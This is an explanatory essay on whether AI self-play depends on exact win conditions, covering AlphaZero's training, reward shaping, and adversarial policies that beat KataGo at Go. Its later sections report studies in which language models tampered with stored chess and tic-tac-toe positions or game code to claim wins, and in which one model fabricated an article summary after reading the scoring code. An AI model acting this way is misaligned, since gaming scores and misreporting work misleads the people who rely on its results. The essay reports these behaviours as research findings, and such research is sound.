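# Does self-play depend on exactly specified win conditions?

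## What is self-play, and why might it need an exact win condition?

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system by having it play against, or set tasks for, current or past copies of itself. The most famous examples play board games. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published details of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned only by playing itself, without studying human games. It then won 100 games to none against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in the same way and beat the strongest programs built for those games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea back to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that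 learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program that reached expert level through self-play.

Researchers disagree about how far self-play can go outside games, largely because a game ends with a clear winner.

### Rewards, and why designing them is hard

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Because nobody tells the agent which actions to take, the designers can convey what they want only through the reward. Designing the reward by hand is called reward engineering.

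Sometimes a reward is easy to specify. Irpan (2018) describes a simulated pendulum that an agent must hold upright, with a reward that rises as the pendulum nears the vertical. Even with this simple reward, three of ten training runs failed. A reward for a self-driving car is much harder to specify. Its designers would have to write one number that accounts for prompt arrival, the right address, obedience to every law, and a proper weight on human life in dangerous and uncertain situations. They would have to decide how many seconds of delay a slightly safer manoeuvre is worth, and the agent would learn from that figure even if they chose it carelessly.

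The designers could instead give one point at the end of a good trip and nothing otherwise. But an agent that starts by acting at random would almost never complete a good trip, so it would learn almost nothing about what to change. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which gives extra points for steps along the way, but Irpan warns that any shaping may lead the agent to optimise the wrong objective.

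Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the specified reward in a way its designers did not want. *SCOPE* (2026) contains a simple example. In its method, one copy of a language model writes questions about documents, another copy answers them, and a judge model marks the answers against a rubric. The judge tends to give longer answers higher marks, so the answers keep getting longer unless the designers control for length.

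Irpan thinks reward hacking is the exception, and that an agent much more often settles early on a poor habit and never gets out of it. In one run, a simulated cheetah learned to move forward on its back. A perfect reward would rule out reward hacking but not bad habits like this.

### What a game supplies

A board game comes with a win condition, the rule that decides from the final state who has won, lost or drawn. AlphaZero only needed a number for each result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It learns to predict this number from positions in the middle of a game, so the final result can guide every move. Chess and Go are also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so a single result scores both players. They are also easy to put into a simulator, a program that works out the consequences of an agent's actions so that the agent can practise without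 acting in the world. A Go simulator needs little more than the rules of the game written as code.

Self-play supplies an opponent that is always about as good as the agent, because it is the agent itself or a recent copy. When one side finds a new trick, the other has to find a way to counter it. This produces an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder challenges created by the agents' adaptation to one another. Autocurricula can also appear in richer settings than board games, such as OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek, where hiders and seekers kept finding counters to each other's tactics.

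### The argument, and who has made it

These features suggest an explanation of why self-play has done so well, and a prediction about where it will stop:

1. The outcome of a game is exact. The rules settle who won, and nobody has to judge.
2. An agent cannot cheat the outcome. The only way to score a win is to win.
3. Computers can simulate games cheaply and without error.
4. Therefore self-play avoids reward engineering in games, and only there.

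The words "and only there" follow from the three premises only if we also assume that nothing outside games has the same properties. The people who come closest to making the argument mostly don't claim that.

Irpan comes closest to stating the premises together. The essay lists properties shared by the successes of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks). Among them are nearly unlimited experience, a way to introduce self-play, and a clean reward that the agent can learn from and cannot game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in a two-player game. But Irpan says that none of these properties is strictly required, though having more of them is better. Irpan also describes a reward outside games that the agent could not game. A system that designed neural networks was rewarded for the accuracy of each finished network on held-out data. The essay's game examples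 also count against the conclusion. The bots for the video games Dota 2 and Super Smash Bros. Melee used self-play but could also draw on shaped rewards, such as points for damage dealt, so even in games self-play did not always spare designers the work of specifying rewards.

In a 2018 interview with Quanta, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" and doubted that the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily. He was concerned about the objective, and said that skill in crafting it is part of what separates a great machine-learning researcher from an average one. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, was concerned about simulation. She told Quanta that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world." A simulator can teach a robot arm basic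 physics but misses the details of touch, so the arm still has to practise screwing on a bottle cap with a real one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly said that a true and perfect model of an environment is very different from one estimated from data, especially when the reality is complex.

Better simulators would partly address Finn's and Bengio's worries but not Domingos's, because even a perfect simulation of a city's traffic wouldn't include a score for how well a car had driven.

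More recent versions of the argument have dropped the word "game". In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective function (a measure to optimise against), and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. In 2018 Quanta had imagined that a machine might learn to fold proteins by trying to beat its own best score, as if playing a game. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, instead started from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades. It had a clear objective, as in Go, but learned from a large store of data rather than from self-play.

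In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, argues that the best predictor of whether AI will master a task is whether the result is verifiable. For a system to practise the task, the environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible), and rewardable. These conditions are close to the three premises, but they aren't specific to board games. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and finds that studies of self-play cluster in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a program called a verifier can check whether an answer is right. This is evidence about where researchers have found the method convenient, but weaker evidence about where it could work, because people tend to try the easy cases first.

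### "Something out of nothing"

Sutskever expressed the opposite hope in an email to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, fellow founders of OpenAI, on 12 June 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published during its legal dispute with Musk. He called self-play "magical" and argued that agents of similar ability in one environment will each face exactly the right level of challenge, however clever or stupid they are, just as children challenge other children and superintelligences would challenge one another. He also argued that the rules of a competitive game can be simple while the best strategy is immensely complex, so self-play gives "something out of nothing" and an agent can keep getting more intelligent without bound.

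The email deals only with how hard the challenge is, so it doesn't show that competition in a simple contest would be enough to produce intelligence. Whoever writes the rules still decides what the challenge is about, and a contest that rewards bluffing will produce bluffers. Strength against oneself also may not carry over to other opponents. A month later Sutskever reported that OpenAI's Dota 2 bot had beaten its best human tester but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly", although each extra day of training made this harder. Irpan describes a starker case from another group's experiment, in which pairs of agents learned laser tag against each other. When an agent from one run played an agent from a second run that differed only in its random starting point, it no longer played sensibly. Irpan guesses that self-play goes well when both sides learn at the same pace, and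 that when one learns much faster it overfits to beating a weak opponent.

Sutskever has since narrowed the claim. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-play had been attractive because it offered a way to make models from computing power without data. But he called the old form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow", though good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He thinks self-play has found a use in a different form, where one model has an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

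Noam Brown of OpenAI has given a detailed account of why this hope is hard to realize. Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, the program that beat four professional poker players in 2017, and Brown later worked on Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. In the 2025 Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown grants that the analogy with AlphaGo is tempting. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved greatly by searching ahead during play, and finally became superhuman through self-play. Language models have learned from human text and improved greatly through longer reasoning, so self-play seems like the next step.

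Brown objects that Go is a special case because it is a two-player zero-sum game. Every such game has a minimax strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result against any opponent, and self-play with a suitable learning method converges to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. A player who does this wins, loses and draws equally often, whatever the opponent does. In Go and chess, people want a program to have a strategy that no opponent can beat. In Diplomacy, where seven players have to cooperate as well as compete, Brown found that the same defensive approach worked badly and that a program had to adapt to the people it was playing with. *Multi-Agent AI* (Huang, 2025), notes on a lecture Brown gave at Berkeley, records the diagnosis that people's intuitions about self-play are overfit to Go and chess.

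### Three claims that the argument runs together

"Self-play needs an exact win condition" can mean three things, and the later sections test all of them. The differences are easy to miss in chess, because people only want a chess program to win by the rules.

The claim that self-play needs an exact win condition can mean that learning will not progress at all without one. Karpathy's point about practice and the pattern in the language-model studies both fit this reading. Brown disagrees, at least for reinforcement learning in general. His counterexample is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports. No mechanical check can determine which report is best, but people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and Brown thinks that is enough for the models to improve. A contest with a clear scoring rule doesn't guarantee progress either. *Toward Training Superintelligent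 Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that self-play in Go and chess will reach superhuman level given enough computing power, but it shows that when one agent sets tasks and another solves them, a clever enough task-setter has strategies that leave the solver learning nothing useful.

It can also mean that without an exact outcome *the agent will learn to cheat*, which is what Irpan's word "ungameable" refers to. The ever-longer answers in *SCOPE* are the kind of case that supports this claim. They also show why it is separate from the claim about progress, since the agent was still improving, but at getting favorable verdicts from the judge.

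Or it can mean that an exact outcome is needed for *winning to coincide with what people want*. This is Domingos's concern and the core of Brown's, and here exactness may help much less than the argument suggests. Brown imagines one model that poses hard mathematics problems and another that tries to solve them. The poser could win by repeatedly asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. A calculator can mark every answer correctly, and neither model has broken a rule, yet the solver is not getting better at the mathematics people care about. Even two-player poker, which is zero-sum and exactly scored, has a similar problem. A minimax player will not lose on average to anyone, but takes less money from a weak opponent than a player who studies that opponent's mistakes, and the rules of poker don't determine which of the two is the better player.

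## How does a bare win or loss replace a hand-written reward?

A game of Go can last 300 moves, and AlphaZero received only a single number at the end, with no indication of which moves had won or lost the game. This reward is as sparse as giving a driving agent one point for a good trip, which would teach the agent almost nothing.

Board games have an advantage because even random play produces results from the first day of training. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. But a win between random players gives very little information about any single move. AlphaZero learns much more from the result because it searches ahead, plays an opponent of its own strength, and plays zero-sum games.

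### One turn of the loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero as a neural network joined to a search program. The network takes a board position s and returns two things, written (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, gives a probability to each possible move. The second, v, is a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. The network's adjustable parameters, together called θ, start at random values. Training then repeats four steps:

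1. Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. In training it ran 800 simulated lines of play per move.
2. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. These proportions are the search probabilities, π. The same network and search play both sides.
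3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to the final position and gets the result z (+1, 0 or −1). It stores every position from the game with its π and z, counting z from the side of whoever was about to move.
4. The program adjusts θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The next games use the new parameters.

During the search, each simulated line starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

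U = k · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability the network gives the move, and k is a constant. The program tries moves with a high P early, but a move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so it keeps getting simulations only if its average value stays high. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value v, and the program passes v back up the line to update the averages. It flips the sign at each turn because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. If the line reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact score from the rules instead of an estimate.

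Step 4 consists of making one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network's v was 0.6 and the player then lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, it is 0.16. Similar positions lead to wins in some games and losses in others, and the value of v that minimises the total squared error is the average result.

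The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. It is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's, and it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the search gave 0.9 to a move that the network gave 0.1, that move would add about 2.1 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 if the network had also given it 0.9. The third term is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

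AlphaZero's training objective has no term for captured pieces, territory or a safe king. Conventional chess programs of the time gave such features weights, many of them tuned by hand. AlphaZero's only outside measure of success is the score of a finished game. Training this way, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself.

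### How one result reaches every move

The result z trains only the network's estimate of who is winning, while the search trains its choice of moves. Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind who has rebuilt AlphaGo, explains why this matters in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He supposes that two equal players meet in 100 games of 300 moves each, and that one of them wins 51 games because of a single unusually good move. A simple learning rule would reinforce every move that the winner of each game made, though only one move in roughly 30,000 is useful to learn from and the rest are noise. Such a rule can still work, but it needs an enormous number of games.

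AlphaZero avoids most of this problem because the search proposes an improvement for each move separately, in lost games as well as won ones. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was with search than without it. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search it rated 5,185. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. So in each round of training the network learns to imitate a much stronger player, and the next search uses the improved network.

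This works only if v is roughly right, and at the start of training v is meaningless. According to Jang, the first stretch of training mostly teaches the network to recognise who has won. That is easiest near the end of a game, when little is undecided, and the search then carries those values back to earlier positions. Jang also warns that search is not guaranteed to improve play. If the network misjudges late positions, the errors travel up the tree, and the search can recommend worse moves than the network would have chosen alone. In AlphaZero, the exact final score is therefore both the reward and the fixed reference for correcting every other estimate.

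### Why an equal opponent makes the result informative

How much a yes-or-no result can teach depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. If the agent wins with probability w, and we leave draws aside, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w)

If an agent wins 1% of its games, the result of each game can carry about 0.08 bits of information on average. A win is surprising and carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred games, so wins contribute 0.066 bits to the average. Losses are expected and contribute about 0.014 bits. At a 50% win rate the average is exactly 1 bit, so the weaker agent has to play about twelve games to get as much information as one even game can carry.

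The variance of the result, which measures how much it varies from game to game, has the same shape. For a score of +1 or −1, it equals 4w(1 − w).

| Chance of winning | Information per game (bits) | Variance of the ±1 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The last row matters as much as the first, since an agent that nearly always wins learns as little from the result as one that nearly always loses. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, reach the same conclusion from the Elo model, in which the chance of winning, w, is an S-shaped curve of the difference in rating. Learning follows the slope of that curve, which is proportional to w(1 − w). When w is 1% or 99%, the slope is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%, so a slightly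 better move barely changes the agent's chances. In self-play the opponent improves whenever the agent does, which keeps w near 50%, where the curve is steepest.

These figures are upper limits. A coin toss also carries one bit, but that bit contains no information about how to play Go. Games between Jang's two equal players produce close to one bit each, but nearly all of it is luck. An equal opponent makes it possible for the result to depend on how well the agent played, and the search then provides most of the information about which moves were better.

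When a lone agent faces a fixed, hard task with the same yes-or-no reward, its chance of success depends only on its own skill. If that chance starts at 1 in 100,000, the agent will make about 100,000 attempts before its first success, and every attempt until then earns the same reward. If it ever masters the task, the reward becomes uninformative again, and someone has to find a harder task.

Developers often train language models on this kind of signal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes training in which a model receives a single number, often only success or failure, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments). This works partly because the models have already learned from a vast amount of human text, so their chance of success on many tasks is well above zero before this training starts.

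A lone agent can get something like an equal opponent by competing against its own recent past. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) applied this to bin packing, the problem of fitting a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. The program kept its 250 most recent scores. A new packing earned +1 if it beat a chosen threshold among them, such as the 75th percentile, and −1 if it did not. The agent learned faster than the same program trained on the raw score. On the larger problems, the best threshold was the median, which corresponds to an opponent of equal strength.

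This substitute needs a score with many levels, here the compactness of the packing, because a pass-or-fail task gives it nothing to rank. The comparison is also noisier than in a real game. A packing can score badly just because the boxes were hard to pack, whereas two Go players share the same board.

### Why beating yourself can stand in for beating anyone

Playing against an equal opponent keeps the agent learning, but we also want what it learns to work against opponents it hasn't trained against. There is good reason to expect this in a two-player zero-sum game.

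Let u(x, y) be the average result of strategy x against strategy y, and suppose both players have the same options, as in rock-paper-scissors. (Chess gives White the first move, but we can treat two games with the colours swapped as one contest.) Because one side's gain is the other's loss, u(x, y) = −u(y, x), and any strategy scores 0 against itself. Now suppose self-play arrives at a strategy x that cannot be improved against a copy of itself. Then u(y, x) ≤ 0 for every y, so u(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y. This means x does not lose, on average, to any strategy, which makes it a minimax strategy. The argument requires the game to be zero-sum, because otherwise u(y, x) ≤ 0 would not imply u(x, y) ≥ 0.

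Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a copy that always plays paper against that player wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25, so training shifts play toward paper. Against the minimax mix of a third each, no switch gains anything, so the results no longer favor any change. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a point a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone.

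In Go and chess, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, both players see the whole position and take turns, so a minimax player does not need to randomise or remember how a particular opponent behaves. AlphaZero therefore has no model of its opponent.

The argument is weakest at the word "every". A training run tests its current strategy only against the alternatives it happens to try, and an untried one may still beat it. Plain self-play, where each new agent trains only against the latest one, also assumes that an agent that beats the latest version will beat the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an agent can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without getting stronger.

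As a precaution, DeepMind let a new AlphaGo Zero network replace the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Silver and colleagues saw steady progress without the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect, and AlphaZero dropped the test. These results cover Go, chess and shogi, and they don't prove that self-play always reaches a minimax strategy.

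AlphaZero didn't quite reach minimax play in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. Most experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If they are right, a true minimax player would have lost none.

### What people still specified

AlphaZero's designers wrote no reward for good play, but they did make a number of decisions about the game and its result:

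- The legal moves. The program had a complete copy of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to rule out illegal ones. The network's input also included facts that the rules depend on, such as the right to castle and the number of times a position had occurred.
- The scoring rule. For Go, DeepMind trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, because the rules that people use can leave the score undefined if a game stops early.
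- The value of a draw. DeepMind set it at 0, halfway between a win and a loss.
- The cap on game length. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and the program scored the position as it stood. In chess and shogi the designers chose a limit based on the typical length of a game and counted anything longer as a draw.
- When to resign. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero gave up games that looked lost.

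Most of these details come straight from the rule book, and together they take far less specifying than a reward for driving. Still, some of them affect how the program plays. If a draw scores 0, a certain draw is worth the same as an even gamble between winning and losing. If the designers had scored it −0.5 for both sides, the program would have given up a certain draw for any gamble with more than a 25% chance of winning, and chess would no longer have been zero-sum.

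Resigning is a less obvious case. Jang explains that a program that always resigns early stops seeing endgame positions in its training data and forgets how to judge them, which makes its search worse. DeepMind therefore played 10% of games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. It could measure that rate only because the games played to the end had exact results.

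A bare win-or-loss reward ignores the size of a win. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran et al., 2019) describes how programs trained this way make slack moves once they are safely ahead and occasionally lose the lead. KataGo, a later Go program, gave larger wins a larger reward, using a curve its developer tuned by hand. This brought back a little of the reward engineering that self-play was supposed to remove.

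Schmidt and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a hand-tuned reward without the tuning. People only had to rank the possible outcomes, for example a quick win above a slow one. The program's reward was then the fraction of recent self-play games that had ended worse for its side. The researchers tested this method on a game in which two chess kings try to get past each other on a board three squares wide and nine long. Agents trained on the bare win, draw or loss took a long time to learn to finish won games quickly, and even at the end of training they resisted weakly in lost positions. Agents with a hand-tuned reward for speed learned quickly, but the experimenters graded them with the same formula used as their reward. The agent given only a ranking started more slowly but learned to play optimally in a similar time to the agents with the hand-tuned reward.

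It is a toy game, and the method had not yet been tested on Go. But the result suggests that self-play can work without an exact number for each outcome, as long as people can say which of two outcomes is better.

In games where untrained agents rarely reach a decisive result, designers have added other rewards to the win or loss. Dota 2 bots such as OpenAI Five had shaped rewards. The simulated sumo wrestlers in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) at first needed a bonus to encourage exploration. The researchers gradually withdrew it because wrestlers that kept receiving it fought worse or ended up maximising one part of the bonus.

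## Are game outcomes really exact and impossible to cheat?

Any error in the final score would have directly affected AlphaZero's play. When a computer runs a game, the winner can depend on whether we go by the written rules, the program that applies them and reports a result, or the game people mean to play. These three nearly always agree, but researchers have found disagreements in Go, tic-tac-toe and chess, and in each case a program won by exploiting one.

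### People and programs score Go differently

The result of a Go game between people depends partly on human judgement. Players take turns placing stones, trying to surround as much of the board as possible, and capture enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. Stones that cannot escape capture are "dead", but players rarely bother to capture them all. When both players think there is nothing left to fight for, they pass, agree on which stones are dead and remove those before counting the score. Jang says that people stop dozens of moves before a game is fully played out, and strong players perhaps a hundred. If the players disagree about a group of stones, they play on or a referee decides.

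The Tromp-Taylor rules, which DeepMind used to train its Go programs, require no such judgement. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and every stone still on the board counts as alive. Each player scores one for each of their stones and one for each empty point that connects, directly or through other empty points, only to their colour.

Suppose Black has walled off 20 points in Go, with one doomed white stone in the middle. People would remove the stone and give Black all 20 points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the 19 empty points connect to both the black wall and the white stone, so neither player gets them, and White gets 1 point for the stone. Black's margin there goes from 20 points to -1, a swing of 21 points, which is more than three times the 6.5 points White often receives for moving second.

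The difference disappears if Black captures the stone. Black plays on the four points around it, and White can do nothing useful to respond. Black then has four new stones and 16 empty points, which makes 20 again. Black loses no points by doing this, because a stone and an empty point are worth the same. A program that trains under these rules should therefore learn to capture such stones before it passes, and once it does, its results will match the ones people would reach.

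### Winning by getting the opponent to pass

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had learned this imperfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

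The adversary took a small territory in one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones across it. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored points for its corner, while its scattered stones spoiled KataGo's territory, just as the single white stone spoils Black's 20 points.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5% and a winning margin of about 134 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

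Many people thought this proved little. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use. One thought KataGo deserved praise for playing the game its users care about instead of optimising for a computer convention. The researchers partly agree on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. They say KataGo could easily have captured most of the scattered stones, so its high estimate of its chances of winning was "in a way" right.

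Some commenters wrongly said that Wang and colleagues had made KataGo play under rules it had not trained on. KataGo had trained under many sets of rules, with the current set given to its network as an input. The experiment used a version of Tromp-Taylor that was at least as common in that training as any other. This version removes some dead stones before scoring, but only where the opponent could not save them even with unlimited moves in a row. In Black's 20-point enclosure, White could usually build a living group if Black never answered, so Black would still score nothing there. The same was true of KataGo's territory in the sample games, and a commenter who had blamed the rules withdrew the objection after checking. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people.

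A better version of the objection is that these positions are strange and easy to handle with a little thought. One commenter argued that they may have come up too rarely in self-play for KataGo's network to learn about them. Once KataGo did a small amount of search, simulating at least 32 lines of play per move, this adversary could no longer exploit it.

KataGo lost the game under the coded rules while holding a position that human players would have scored as a win. This is a problem for the claim that games have exact outcomes. Programmers made the outcome of Go exact by replacing a judgement with a convention, and a program that optimises for the convention can win games that human players would call lost.

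### A second attack that doesn't depend on scoring

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this restricted version. But in Go positions called seki, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to steer the restricted KataGo into these positions, where it couldn't pass.

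The researchers also trained a new adversary against the restricted KataGo, which won in a very different way. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the restricted KataGo when it simulated 4,096 lines of play per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 72% of 50 games against an unrestricted KataGo that simulated 10 million lines per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a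 top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

Scoring conventions don't explain these wins, because losing a huge group is a disaster under any rules. The adversary won the game people mean to play, through a blind spot in KataGo, so it wasn't cheating. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle of the kind Balduzzi and colleagues warned about. KataGo had an exact win condition and tens of millions of training games, and self-play still left a flaw that people can learn to exploit.

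KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the updated network, again with 4,096 simulated lines per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others, and newly trained adversaries beat all three:

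- **Extra positions in training.** One adversary beat KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo simulated 512 lines per move. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and then relied on a rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. Another adversary used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even though KataGo simulated 65,536 lines per move.
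- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one beat it in 81% of games at 512 lines per move. That adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's, and it also lost to ring attacks.

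The weakness persisted with a different network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An agent whose only opponent plays at the same strength and reasons the same way may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

Volunteers are still training KataGo, and in April 2026 they began using a new, very strong network for self-play. According to the KataGo training site, the networks' strength ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. Tseng and colleagues tested no network newer than the one from May 2024, so it is unclear how the newest one would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

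### When the program doesn't enforce the game

In the passing attack, the program applied the written rules correctly, but players can also win because of faults in the software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at a version of tic-tac-toe with an unlimited board and five in a row to win. One player was a neural network developed through simulated evolution, which repeatedly keeps the variants that win most and makes small changes to them. The network could choose points extremely far from the rest of the game, and evolution favored opening with such a move because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant point, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

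Under the written rules, a program won by getting five in a row. In practice, a program also won if its opponent stopped running. Both conditions were precise, and a computer could check them. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents similarly exploited errors in their simulator's physics.

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) shows that the program running a game can record a win that the game's rules don't allow. The researchers gave language models access to a computer and told them to win at chess against an engine they had almost no chance of beating fairly. Some models tampered with the environment instead, for example by changing the stored position to one in which they were winning. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this kind of tampering in about 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%, without any hint from the researchers. Older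 models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Most of the attempts failed, but o1-preview won this way in about 6% of its games.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes the same behaviour in tic-tac-toe. It quotes models that planned to rewrite the board so that they already had two marks in a row, and others that changed the game's code so that a full board counted as a win for them. Some of these models were given prompts that encouraged creative solutions, so the quotations are better evidence that models can find such tricks than of how often they would use them without that encouragement.

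The rules of chess don't mention editing files, because nobody playing on a wooden board could do anything similar. Telling a model to "win" therefore leaves open a route that the person giving the instruction never considered. Checkmate is just as exact in these experiments as it was for AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's program offered it only legal moves and gave it no access to the stored position or the code that scored the game. Even when the outcome is exact, someone has to prevent the agent from tampering with the game.

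*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a follow-up, tested models on ordinary tasks instead of games. In each of its eight settings, a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only that every answer was there and in the right format, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

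Every model in the study exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and programming with checkable answers. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The earlier models were sometimes too weak to carry out the exploit, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, but it suggests that training on exactly scored tasks can make models more inclined to pursue the score itself.

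### What "unhackable" means

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy, written π, is a way of choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that the policy earns by the measure people care about, and J₂(π) the average it earns by the measure used in training. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair of measures is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

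J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement during training but makes things worse by the measure people care about. If the set contains no such pair, the measures are unhackable.

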